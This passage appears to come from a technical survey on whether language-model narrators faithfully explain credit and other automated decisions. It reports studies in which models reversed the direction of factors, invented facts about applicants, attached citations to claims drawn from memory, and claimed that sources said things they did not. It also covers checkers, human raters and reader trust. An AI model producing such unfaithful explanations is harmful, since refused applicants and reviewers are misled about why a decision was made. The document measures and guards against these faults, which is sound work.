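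| Llama 3 70B | 5–6% | 31% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1–3% | 24–27% | 98–99% |
| Mistral Large | 2–4% | 15–18% | 98–99% |

The models copied the reversed order and the numbers almost perfectly, so careless reading doesn't explain the restored signs. In the exam data, they most often restored the sign for past failures, which the reversed table showed as raising a student's chance of passing. A checker that compared only numbers would have accepted nearly all of these narratives.

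The prompt also asked the models to suggest why each input had its effect. Reasons for the usual direction are much easier to think of than reasons for the reversed one, so the models might have restored fewer signs if the prompt had asked only for the direction.

The researchers also tried to detect unreasonable explanations with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Perplexity rose for all but five of the 47 single statements they rewrote to be unreasonable. But it didn't rise consistently for the narratives based on reversed tables, and it fell for two of the four models. The models had apparently generated plausible reasons for implausible effects, so a test of plausibility is a poor way to detect this fault.

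These models are all old, and few lenders will produce a table as odd as the reversed ones, though real tables can also contain surprising entries.

### Real decisions with surprising reasons

Van den Bulck and colleagues took 100 people from each of four datasets: German loan applicants from the 1970s, employees in Saudi Arabia, Portuguese school students and American law school applicants. A statistical model had predicted a bad outcome for each person, and the researchers paired each prediction with an adverse decision, such as a refused loan or compulsory remedial classes. Five language models then explained each decision in at most 250 words. Each prompt contained the person's profile, the predicted probability, the decision threshold, and the statistical model's three most important inputs with their SHAP values.

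| Model | Values correct | Signs correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The sign scores make the weaker models look better than they are. Everyone in the study had received an adverse decision, so a language model that calls a factor unfavourable will often be right without reading its sign. The two small models, Ministral 14B and GPT-4o mini, described 51–59% of the favourable factors as unfavourable, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The published figures imply that roughly 40% of the factors were favourable, so a model that called every factor unfavourable would have scored about 60%, not far below GPT-4o mini's 71.2%.

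Most of the errors involved values that sound worse than they were. In the German data, having no checking account, no known savings or a "critical" credit history counted in the applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described these values correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did 80–94% of the time. In the Saudi data, one to five years of work experience was always favourable. GPT-4o mini described it as unfavourable in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment".

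For a third of the students, all three of the most important factors pointed towards passing. The threshold for remedial classes was a 10% predicted risk of failing, so a student could have three favourable factors and still exceed it. A narrator could have explained this, because the prompt contained both the probability and the threshold. Instead, Ministral 14B and Mistral Large sometimes described the favourable factors as risks. For instance, they told students who had never failed a class, "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

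GPT-4o mini also replaced some Saudi employees' actual data with the most common values among accepted employees, then used the new values to explain the decision. It wrote that employees who had received outside job offers had few, which "might suggest a lack of confidence" in their current role.

Three of the five language models mentioned students' health in some explanations, even though the prompt stated that the statistical model had not used it. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 27.9% of explanations for students in poor health and 1.8% of those for other students. Nearly half of its mentions described health as affecting the outcome.

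These errors include both unsupported facts and unsupported edges:

| Statement in the narrative | Content of the record | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Short work experience counted against the employee | It counted in the employee's favour | Unsupported edge |
| The student faced challenges in the past | No failed classes | Unsupported fact, plus an unsupported edge if the narrative gives it as a reason |
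| The employee had few outside offers | The employee had outside offers | Unsupported fact |
| Few offers suggest a lack of confidence | Nothing about confidence | Unsupported fact |
| Poor health affected the decision | Poor health, not used | Unsupported edge |

A reversed sign counts as an unsupported edge because a recorded favourable effect does not support a claim of an unfavourable one. The health error is the same as the late-payment error in the loan letter.

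### Why the errors fell unevenly

Van den Bulck and colleagues designed their study to compare social groups, and the work experience error shows how a narrator can be less accurate for one group than another even when group membership doesn't affect its output. In the sample, 53% of the women had one to five years' experience, compared with 26% of the men. GPT-4o mini therefore gave the right sign for the most important factor to 37% of women and 70% of men. When the researchers relabelled young employees as older and changed nothing else, accuracy on that sign hardly changed (34% before, 32% after).

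Removing sex, age and health from the prompt is therefore not a reliable remedy and can make the problem worse. GPT-4o mini replaced employees' real values in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included these attributes and in 20 of 38 when it did not.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made few sign errors but treated groups differently. It told 38% of non-white law school applicants, and 12% of white ones, that race and gender had played no part in the decision. The prompt supports this disclaimer, but it takes up space in a 250-word letter. Letters with the disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the less important inputs, compared with 23.6% for those without it. A lender that wants the disclaimer could put it in a fixed footer that doesn't count towards the word limit.

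### Expectation or justification

A narrator may get the sign of a factor's effect wrong because it expects the factor to work in a certain way, or because it has to explain a bad outcome. The credit narrative that Pratama and Tseng audited seems to involve both. They attribute the errors to the model's expectations that high income is good, that loans for new ventures are speculative and that young borrowers are risky. This fits the venture loan, which was presented as a risk in the narrative although it lowered the risk in the record. It doesn't fit income, which was presented as raising the risk, the opposite of the expected effect. The model had to explain a "high" risk level, and it may have presented every factor it mentioned as a reason for it.

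The narrative also omitted the main reason, a requested loan as large as the applicant's yearly income, and cited the applicant's age as a reason, though age was not among the four factors supplied. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking that every factor named is on the supplied list, that its direction is correct and that the largest factor appears. The narrative would have failed all three checks.

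Feedback can both correct and introduce errors caused by expectation. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, one SHAP table showed that a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the narrator described this lack as harmful. Feedback on faithfulness removed most errors like this, but feedback on coherence sometimes included suggestions to reverse the stated direction of a factor's effect to better match common sense.

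### Citations for claims from memory

A narrator can also take a claim from memory and attach a citation to it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens with a simple substitution:

1. Ask a question, supply passages that contain the answer and record a value that appears in both the passages and the model's answer, usually a date.
2. Replace that value with a false one everywhere in the passages, including the titles.
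3. Ask the question again.

If the answer now contains the false value, the model used the passages. If it still contains the original value, the model used its memory. Abbas and colleagues discard answers with neither value, or with both, unless they can tell which one the model asserts. With $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ for the number of answers that assert the original and the false value, the rate of reliance on memory is

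$$r = \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{old}} + n_{\text{new}}}$$

The experiment covered six fairly old open models, with 800 questions each. The rate ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, to 15.7% (70 of 446) for Llama 3.1 8B. It also rose as the false date became less believable. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was off by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200 years. This agrees with the SHAP experiments, in which narrators departed most from entries that were hard to believe.

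The four larger models attached a citation to 89–100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same share as for claims they took from the passages. An entailment checker did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of claim apart, even when it read only the cited passage. Searching the cited passage for the claimed date would have done much better. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the cited passages contained that date in none of the 35 cases from memory and in 96.5% of the cited cases from the passages. But the search works only because the researchers had changed the passages.

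In about a quarter of cases, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, instead gave the false date from the passage, added the date it remembered and objected that the source seemed wrong. A lender might want its staff to see such an objection about a loan file, since the file could be wrong. In the letter to the applicant, however, the remembered value would be a claim that the file doesn't support.

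A language model is very unlikely to have memorised one applicant's income, so a loan narrator has less to recall than a model that answers trivia questions. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on unfamiliar details by replacing the names, dates and numbers in 100 encyclopaedia excerpts with invented ones, while keeping the structure of the questions the same. All nine models did worse on reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, with drops of up to 15.7%. But when they failed, they rarely gave the answer from the original excerpt.

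For a lender, this suggests that a narrator's general expectations about borrowers are a greater danger than the facts it recalls. It also means that a narrator's results on famous people and companies may overstate how well it will handle an unknown applicant's loan file.

### Changing only a source's authority

N4 in the loan graph is the lender's internal rule, and N5 has a note that the lender did not use it. For both nodes, the narrator must respond correctly to a label. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested how models respond to such labels, but their models chose actions rather than writing explanations.

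Each of the 450 tasks had one correct action, such as exchanging an item for a customer. The researchers added a statement to the prompt that either supported this action or suggested another one. They ran each prompt in two versions that differed only in the statement's label, which attributed it to either a trusted current source or an untrusted external one. Both versions also contained a policy on which sources the model could rely on.

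Across five open-weight models, the two versions led to different actions in 5.4% of cases when the statement suggested another action, and in 1.7% when it supported the correct one. These figures show that the label matters, but not whether it matters enough. The error rates are more useful for that:

| Prompt | Wrong actions |
|---|---|
| No added statement | 6.7% |
| Competing statement with an untrusted label | 9.5% |
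| Competing statement with a trusted label | 12.2% |

The untrusted label removed about half of the extra errors. The researchers also measured how strongly four of the models favoured the correct action, using log-odds. A competing statement lowered the log-odds by 2.08 with a trusted label and by 1.10, about half as much, with an untrusted one.

The written policy helped some models much more than others. Without it, the error rate when an untrusted competing statement was present rose from 9.5% to 14.9%. Most of that difference came from one Mistral model, where the policy cut the error rate by 18 percentage points, while one DeepSeek model did not benefit.

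The researchers also removed valid evidence to see whether the model would then rely on the untrusted evidence. In one task, a traveller had authorised two bags, but the prompt also included an outdated preference for four. The model correctly chose two. When the researchers removed the authorisation, it chose four, and when they also removed the outdated preference, it chose two again. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of the comparisons. The researchers built these tasks to contain conflicting evidence, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

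If a narrator responds to labels as these models did, the note on N5 will make it less likely to blame the late payment but won't rule that out. Leaving N5 out of the prompt would be safer, unless the letter needs to mention it. The audit can't show whether a narrator would describe an internal rule as law. To test this directly, one could give the narrator the same loan graph twice, with N4 marked once as an internal rule and once as a statute, and count how often its wording changes to match.

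### How accurately models read a narrative

For most of the SHAP results above, a second model lists the ranks, signs and values in each narrative, and code compares them with the table. If this extractor misreads a narrative, the score will be wrong.

In one of two tests of their extractor, GPT-4o, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues generated 60 narratives from tables with shuffled SHAP values. Using the extractor's output, the code flagged all 60. But one wrong rank or sign was enough to flag a narrative, and a shuffled table usually produces several. The extractor could therefore have missed some errors in every narrative without changing the result.

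They then used 60 narratives written by their own team. The code flagged eight, of which seven contained a mistake or an ambiguous statement and one was a false alarm. The researchers assumed that the other 52 were sound, which gives a false alarm rate of 1 in 53. The seven faulty narratives also show that people make mistakes when they turn SHAP tables into prose.

Van den Bulck and colleagues used a different extractor, Grok 4.20, and checked 100 of its extractions by hand. Of these, 94 were fully correct. The other six had one error each: three wrong values, one wrong sign, one wrong choice of the top three factors and one missed probability. Each extraction covers about ten items, so about 0.6% of the items were wrong.

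These low error rates apply only to ranks, signs and values, not to invented reasons.

### A model reviewer and exact code on the same graphs

Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, compared a model with ordinary code on a task both can do. They started with 112 short texts for which people had drawn correct argument graphs of three to ten nodes. They then planted one structural defect at a time and asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to review every graph three times.

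| Planted defect | Graphs | Found in at least one review | Found in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing field | 111 | 96% | 93% |
| Duplicate identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| Link to a node that does not exist | 112 | 100% | 100% |
| Circular support | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The model found nearly all the planted errors, but it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%). With this sample size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%. On 6.2% of the correct graphs, the model changed its verdict between identical requests. Code finds all four defects every time, by construction, and raises no false alarms. It took about a millisecond per graph, while the model took nearly three seconds.

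The false alarms were more common for graphs that contained exceptions (13.8%) than for those that didn't (5.6%). In some cases, the model misread a statement that blocks an argument as one that supports it. Decision graphs contain similar nodes, such as a waiver that stops a rule from applying, so a reviewer might well object to a correct letter that describes one.

Bąba and Chudziak also found a type of error that neither the code nor the reviewer could detect. Their format had a field for the type of argument that accepted any text, and the same model entered an invalid type for 27 of 385 arguments. It made no such errors in the fields with fixed lists. This matters for authority, because a lender that records the origin of a rule as free text may end up with entries like "policy", "regulatory policy" and "required", which code can't reliably compare with a letter. A fixed list, such as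 "statute", "regulation" and "internal rule", avoids the problem.

The study covers one model and one collection of small graphs. It tests only structure, not whether prose follows from a graph, which code cannot fully check.

### Contradicted claims and absent claims

A checker's error rate depends on what is wrong with the claim. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested seven models on claims about court decisions. The models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted, but 15.4% of the claims that it didn't address. Even GLM-4.7, the best at rejecting contradicted claims, accepted 1.2% of those and 9.6% of the unaddressed ones.

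Most unsupported facts in a decision letter will be missing from the graph rather than contradicted by it. For example, nothing in the graph contradicts "your monthly income is unstable", whereas "your monthly debt payments are 2,400" conflicts with N2. A lender that tests its checker only with altered numbers and reversed signs will therefore probably overestimate how well the checker catches invented facts.

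Models can also invent supporting text when they check citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) planted errors in citations and asked models to find them. When a model missed a citation to the wrong page, about two thirds of the time it claimed that the page "expressly states" supporting text that wasn't there. Searching the page for the exact words the model quoted would catch this.

The researchers also tried prompts that tied the check more closely to the cited page. Models then found more of the errors, but the false alarm rate rose by 1.0 to 24.7 percentage points.

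### Planted errors are easier to find than real ones

A high score on planted errors doesn't guarantee a high score on the errors a narrator makes by itself. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compares the two for a system that answers questions from a database. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each. The system withheld every answer with an error that code was responsible for finding, and 70–90% of those with errors that depended on a model's judgement. But it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself.

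The system also withheld between a third and two fifths of the unaltered correct answers, so it was only slightly more likely to withhold a real wrong answer than a correct one. The results for planted errors alone would not have shown this.

Real errors are probably harder to catch than planted ones because they come from misunderstandings that make sense in context. A planted error is often a single change to an otherwise sound answer, and whoever plants it usually has a particular check in mind. Using a language model to plant the errors doesn't solve this. *Is this Citation on Point?* reports that the model often altered text unrelated to the citation, which made the test cases invalid.

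Planted-error tests can also overstate a checker's false alarm rate. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 answers that a judging model had flagged although they did not contain the planted error. In 22 of them, the judge had found a different, genuine error. Two more were mistakes in the test's labels, and the last was unclear. Bąba and Chudziak's count of false alarms is less likely to be too high, because people had drawn the graphs and the researchers counted only objections to the parts those people had marked.

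The most direct way to measure the errors a checker misses is to have experts review the claims it accepted. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts who did not know the checker's verdicts reviewed 100 accepted claims and found that five were wrong. The sample deliberately included extra claims on which a second model had disagreed with the first. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7–6.7%).

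Disagreement between the models was a strong warning sign. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong, compared with two of the 89 the researchers picked at random. These numbers are small, but they suggest that if a lender has limited staff, they should read the disputed sentences first, along with a few undisputed ones.

### Tests on newer models

The narrators in the SHAP experiments all date from before mid-2026. The improvement from GPT-4o mini to Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggests that newer models will restore fewer signs. But even Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the sign wrong for about 1.4% of factors, which would affect up to about 4% of letters if each letter gave three factors.

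*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) examines a related question in newer models. The researchers ran 11 leading ones, including GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in early October 2026. Each of the 1,708 questions came in two versions, one with a correct suggestion from the user and one with a wrong suggestion, and the model had to add a line stating what it had relied on. The researchers also collected four answers to each question without a suggestion, to find out whether the suggestion had influenced the model.

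The models wrote a readable line in at least 98.9% of responses, so formatting does not explain the low scores in this test. When the models left the suggestion out of the line, they didn't often mention it elsewhere in the response either. A lender therefore shouldn't assume that a recent narrator's citations show which nodes it used, even if every citation supports the text.

A lender can run the reversed-evidence test itself on whichever model it plans to use. It could take several hundred of its own graphs, reverse one rule or sign in each, and use code to check which direction is stated in each letter. If the usual direction appears in none of 300 letters, the true rate of this error is probably below 1% for similar graphs. The test set should also include decisions where no listed factor counts against the applicant, because Mistral Large and Ministral 14B invented reasons in those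 cases.

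## Studies of raters, experts and readers

Code can count reversed signs in hundreds of letters, but only studies with human participants can show whether a careful person would call the same things errors, whether an accurate explanation is useful, and whether applicants will look at the citations. Most of these studies are small.

### Raters against the checker

Gupta twice compared the credit-card checker with human judgement, each time with three raters and 25 claims. In the first study, 10 claims had passed the checker and 15 had failed its tests of identifiers, names or numbers. The raters had computer science backgrounds and did not know the checker's results. They saw each claim beside a box of evidence and had to say whether every name and number in the claim appeared in the box.

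The raters' majority judgment matched the checker's on 12 of 24 claims, no better than chance (a kappa of 0.02). The raters also disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time, although the task required only careful reading.

All three raters disagreed with the checker on five claims. They accepted four that it had rejected, mainly because of number formats such as 2400.0, and rejected the "general purchases" claim, which it had passed. The raters read the prose, not the declared fields, so their verdicts and the checker's partly measured different things. Gupta attributes most of the gap to these five claims, but there were 12 disagreements, and the other seven are unexplained.

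The second study examined the rule that each type of claim must cite a certain type of node. Raters saw the claim and the types of node it cited, but not the type the rule required. A majority of raters agreed with the checker's rejection in 22 of 25 cases. The checker had rejected every claim in the sample, so a rater who objected to everything would have agreed with it in all 25. The study therefore can't show how often the rule lets a badly cited claim through.

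One rater agreed with only 71% of the rejections, because that rater accepted a record of the final totals as support for a comparison between cards. That standard is reasonable, though looser than the rule.

Even if the 25 rejections were a random sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 97%. For the first study, the range is 29% to 71%. Estimating such a rate to within five percentage points can take nearly 400 claims. A small sample can prove that a fault exists, as the "general purchases" claim does, but not that it is rare. If 5% of claims had a particular fault, about 28% of samples of 25 would contain no example of it.

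### Accurate explanations that explain nothing

An expert can notice that an explanation is correct but misses the point. Keppens (2026), in *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios*, examined how GPT-5.4 explains the value of legal evidence. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Forensic scientists use such networks to calculate a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence *e* is under the prosecution's hypothesis and under the defence's:

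$$LR = \frac{P(e \mid h_{\text{prosecution}})}{P(e \mid h_{\text{defence}})}$$

A ratio above 1 favours the prosecution. Keppens used four networks with 4 to 14 variables and gave the model three levels of information:

1. The network and anything already observed.
2. The same, plus the exact ratio and the exact probabilities under each hypothesis.
3. All of this, plus "messages", which are numbers that show how strongly each part of the network supports each value of a neighbouring variable.

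In one case, investigators find traces of the victim on the suspect, then traces of the suspect on the victim. The second discovery adds less than it would alone, because the first already suggests contact. The correct ratio for the second discovery is about 18. With only the network, nearly half of 100 answers gave about 390, the ratio one gets by ignoring the first discovery. A typical explanation then added a false reason why the first discovery made no difference. When Keppens supplied the exact values, every answer had the correct ratio.

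A simple lookup would catch the 390 if the evidence contained the 18, but it would miss the problem in another case, where a juror learns after an acquittal that the defendant has committed earlier offences. The ratio here is 0.66, so the discovery favours the defence. This is because hard evidence usually accounts for the charge against a guilty defendant, while there is probably little hard evidence against an innocent one, which makes earlier offences a more likely reason for the charge.

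When given the exact values, GPT-5.4 wrote that earlier offences were less probable under guilt (0.11) than under innocence (0.17), so the evidence mildly favoured the defence. The numbers are correct and the conclusion follows from them, so this text would pass a numerical check and should pass an entailment check, but it only restates the ratio in words. When given the messages, the model often described the competing explanation for the charge.

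The messages may not have been essential, because the model also gave this explanation without them when Keppens asked how the result could be true. Keppens alone assessed the explanations, without a fixed scoring scheme, and did not count how often each prompt produced the better one. The study therefore shows that a faithful explanation can be unhelpful, but provides little evidence about how much the messages help. It is safer for a lender to put the reason for any surprising effect in the graph, so that the narrator doesn't have to omit or guess it.

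Keppens also tried to draw the model into overstating the evidence, by suggesting that the suspect was now 18 times more likely to be guilty. The model replied that the evidence was 18 times more probable if the suspect was guilty, which is a different claim. This is an encouraging sign that the model can avoid claiming unsupported authority, but one example doesn't establish an error rate.

### Experts and laypeople on the same answers

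Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, compared templates with model-written text directly. They took 20 questions that users had asked about loan or diabetes predictions. For each one, nine experts in AI and 11 laypeople could compare the original template answer with one by an OpenAI model from the GPT-4 family. Technical problems meant that not everyone rated every answer. The ratings below are averages on a scale from 1 to 5:

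| | Experts: template | Experts: model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness, all answers | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness, SHAP answers | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| Factual correctness, answers from background text | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |

Experts found the model's answers less accurate than the template answers, while laypeople saw no significant difference. Both groups preferred the model's answers overall, and laypeople did so even for the SHAP answers. A lender that decided how to write its explanation letters by asking customers which they liked could therefore choose the less accurate method.

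The SHAP errors arose because the researchers had flipped the chart's axis so that positive bars always pointed towards a good outcome. The prompt explained this, but the model sometimes read the chart the usual way. Code that compared each stated direction with the table would catch such errors, so the study shows that experts notice faults that laypeople miss, but not whether they also notice faults that automatic checks miss. Experts rated the two kinds of answer about equally when the evidence was a passage of text for the model to rephrase.

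The individual ratings of correctness are very unreliable. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.018 for experts and 0.036 for laypeople, even though the researchers used only the three raters in each group who agreed most. The averages are some evidence that experts as a group marked the model down, but they don't show which answers were wrong. The expert figures for SHAP come from only 20 ratings of each kind of answer, and the charts did not display for some participants. The significance tests treat ratings by the same person as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

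Feustel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the templates were technical and unpolished. Part of the preference for the model may therefore reflect better writing, which a lender could also achieve by rewriting its templates.

### A model in place of readers

Human studies are slow, so developers often ask a language model which of two texts is better. Gupta had GPT-4o compare 150 pairs of credit-card explanations. In each pair, one explanation was written with the evidence graph and the other without it. GPT-4o judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and saw only the two texts, the user's goal and the chosen cards.

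GPT-4o chose whichever explanation came first in 83% of the 300 comparisons, with no ties. Swapping the order changed the winner in 66% of the pairs. In the other 34%, GPT-4o chose the same text in both orders. That text came first in one of the two orders, so these pairs account for 17 of the 83 percentage points. The remaining 66 points imply that in nearly all the pairs where the winner changed, GPT-4o chose whichever text came first both times. Its verdict depended on the content in only about 51 pairs.

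The judge strongly favoured the explanations written without the graph in those 51 pairs. The published average scores imply that they won about 44. But the comparison was uneven, because the explanations written with the graph contained only the claims that had passed the checker, strung together, while the others were complete and unfiltered. The judge may have been reacting to the gaps rather than to the use of evidence. It also couldn't see the graph, so its preference doesn't show which explanations were more accurate.

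Model judges can also differ from people in how they weigh citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 choices by researchers between pairs of answers to scientific questions, and had four open models judge the same pairs. After controlling for the answers' length and content, they found that when one answer's citations were one standard deviation more varied than its rival's, the researchers were 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose it, and the models were 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely. Unlike the researchers, the models had no access to the cited sources, so they were rewarding how the citations looked.

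### Whether readers check citations

A citation helps an applicant challenge a claim only if the applicant looks at the citation. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, measured how often people look at citations. Each of the 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants saw relevant links, and others saw links taken at random from other people's questions.

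Participants moved the mouse over a citation in 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and 58% of those who saw citations never checked one. Hovering showed only the web address, so even fewer may have read a source. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one. They trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. The researchers report that even random links raised trust compared with none, except when a participant had checked them. Those answers scored about the same as answers without citations (7.55 and 7.73).

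People who checked citations also trusted the answers less. This doesn't show that checking reduces trust, because people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. Even with that instruction, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. A sample of 12 students can't establish a rate for the public, but the result is consistent with the larger study.

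Other evidence suggests that readers reward citations without checking what they support. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's choices between answers from models with web search and found that irrelevant citations increased an answer's appeal almost as much as supporting ones (regression coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). The researchers studied by Hou and colleagues instead preferred answers with fewer citations. They were specialists who could open the sources, which may explain the difference. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, experts also penalised citations that didn't match the reference list.

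A refused applicant has more at stake than someone asking a chatbot a casual question, and might check the letter more carefully, especially if it quotes whole nodes. But a lender shouldn't rely on applicants to find its narrator's mistakes. Adding node numbers to a faulty letter could make people more likely to believe it.

### Whether a better display improves decisions

Showing the evidence for each claim can make readers more cautious without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers and engineers to edit two model-written texts about Mars missions. For one text, participants used an interface that split the model's answers to their questions into claims and matched each claim with evidence from the source papers. For the other, they had ordinary citations that opened the source passage.

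With the detailed interface, trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. But participants kept about as much of the original text. On a similarity scale where 1 means no edits, they scored 0.75 with the detailed interface and 0.73 with ordinary citations. They found the detailed interface harder to use. Over half mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow. These results suggest that distrust alone won't make a busy employee rewrite a letter. The similarity score counts changed words rather than corrected errors, so it can't show whether the edits were better.

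Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured decisions more directly in *GRAPHIONALE*, giving 204 people 15 reasoning problems each. Participants answered each problem, read a model's reasoning, and could then change their answer. For five of the problems, the reasoning led to a wrong answer. Some participants saw the reasoning as organised text, and others saw the same content as a graph of supporting and opposing statements.

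| Effect of the graph compared with text | Verbal problems | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the model's wrong answers | 13 percentage points more | 23 points less |
| Satisfaction rating | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |

The graph increased corrections by 18 points on hard verbal problems but made no reliable difference on easy ones. In both kinds of task, people were more satisfied with the format that led to worse decisions. This is stronger evidence than the rating studies provide, because the researchers assigned formats at random and knew the right answers. But the problems were logic puzzles with one correct solution, and participants had only a small bonus at stake.

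A loan explanation is in words, so a graph might help an employee review a complicated refusal. A graph would probably add little for the six-node example, and an applicant might find it harder to read than a letter.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment with 306 people in the reviewer's position. They judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with a system's advice and explanations. Participants who could explore the explanations in a conversation reported more trust than those who used a dashboard, but both groups followed the advice too often. Having a language model run the conversation made this worse. If the same happens with real loan officers, a fluent account of a provisional refusal could make the human reviewer less likely to catch a mistake.

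None of these experiments gave people a decision letter and asked what they understood from it. A lender could run such a test by giving one group the faithful loan letter and another the faulty one, then asking whether the late payment mattered, whether the law required the refusal and whether a person would still review the decision. With 200 people in each group, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 14 percentage points on any one question.

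## Working systems and legal cases: who holds the authority

A refused applicant needs an accurate letter to learn whether the law required the refusal and whether a person will still review it. It is safest to settle such matters before the narrator writes, by having ordinary code produce the verdict and a named person approve it. Several recent designs divide the work this way. Two public chatbots show what can go wrong when readers take unchecked text as an organisation's official word.

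### An engine that assigns every verdict

*ABDA-NL* is a public web tool for exploring formal models of disputes. Its main example is *Popov v. Hayashi*, an American case in which two men claimed the same baseball. The developers encoded the case as 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules. An argumentation engine, which contains no language model, builds 77 arguments from these and finds 24 attacks between them.

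An argument can attack another by contradicting one of its conclusions or by showing that one of its rules does not apply. For example, one rule is that if Popov testified to having full control of the ball, then normally he had it. Another is that his testimony is not enough on its own, because it was inconsistent and inconsistent testimony is unreliable. This second rule removes his testimony as a reason to believe that he had control, but doesn't show that he lacked it.

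The engine labels the arguments by a fixed procedure:

1. Accept every argument that nothing successfully attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers are all rejected, and return to step 2 until nothing changes.
4. Label the remaining arguments undecided.

A conclusion is accepted if at least one accepted argument supports it, and undecided if only undecided arguments do. Otherwise it is rejected. In this case, the engine accepts that each man has a legitimate claim to the ball and rejects the conclusion that Popov has possession of it.

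The templates that mark rules with "necessarily" or "normally" also produce the explanation of each verdict, as a debate between a proponent and an opponent. The debate follows a formal game in which the proponent has a sure way to win if, and only if, the engine accepts the argument. The reasons on the screen therefore can't support a different verdict from the label.

A language model has two optional jobs in the tool. One is to answer questions about the case:

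1. Code selects passages from the case documents, with at least one excerpt from each, and adds the engine's labels and the rules behind them.
2. The prompt names the engine as the authority. It tells the model to restate the engine's labels, quote sources word for word and ignore any instructions inside the documents.
3. The server checks every citation against the document collection and every quotation against the passages it supplied.
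4. If a draft fails, the model gets it back once with a description of the problem. If the second draft also fails, the user sees only a short notice.

These checks on each answer cover citations and quotations but not verdicts. A model could quote the court's ruling accurately and then write that Popov had possession. To guard against this, the developers admit a model only if it passes every test case in every repetition, which requires, among other things, that every verdict it reports match the engine's.

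That standard is strict, but how strict depends on the number of runs, which the paper does not give. If the test had 100 independent runs, a model with a 1% chance of making a mistake on each run would still pass about 37% of the time. A lender could instead use a template to print the verdict above the model's answer, so that the reader always sees the correct verdict.

The model's other job is to translate a user's plain-English rule into the formal language. Code rejects malformed proposals, and the model gets up to three attempts. A second model call adds advisory notes, and the user then sees the proposal as a sentence and in formal notation before deciding whether to apply it. AI coding agents can also operate the tool on a user's behalf and can review and apply the proposal themselves, so a rule can enter the model of the dispute without any person having read it.

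The paper reports no results from users. It shows that developers can build this division of labour and run it as a public service, but not whether readers understand the difference between "rejected" and "undecided", or how often drafts fail the server's checks.

### A narrator confined only by its prompt

Other designs give the language model the same limited role but don't enforce it. Slany, Amling and colleagues, in *Towards Explainable Multi-Agent Systems with GraphRAG*, describe a system for financial auditors in which statistical models make predictions, a graph stores the results, and GPT-4o mini puts them into words. They intend the text to contain only information from the graph, but rely on the prompt to achieve this.

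In one example, a graph has three nodes: a researcher's name, the title of one publication and a subject area. The text generated from it credits the researcher with "several influential works". The graph contains only one work and nothing about its influence, so "several" is unsupported and "influential" gives the researcher authority that the evidence doesn't support.

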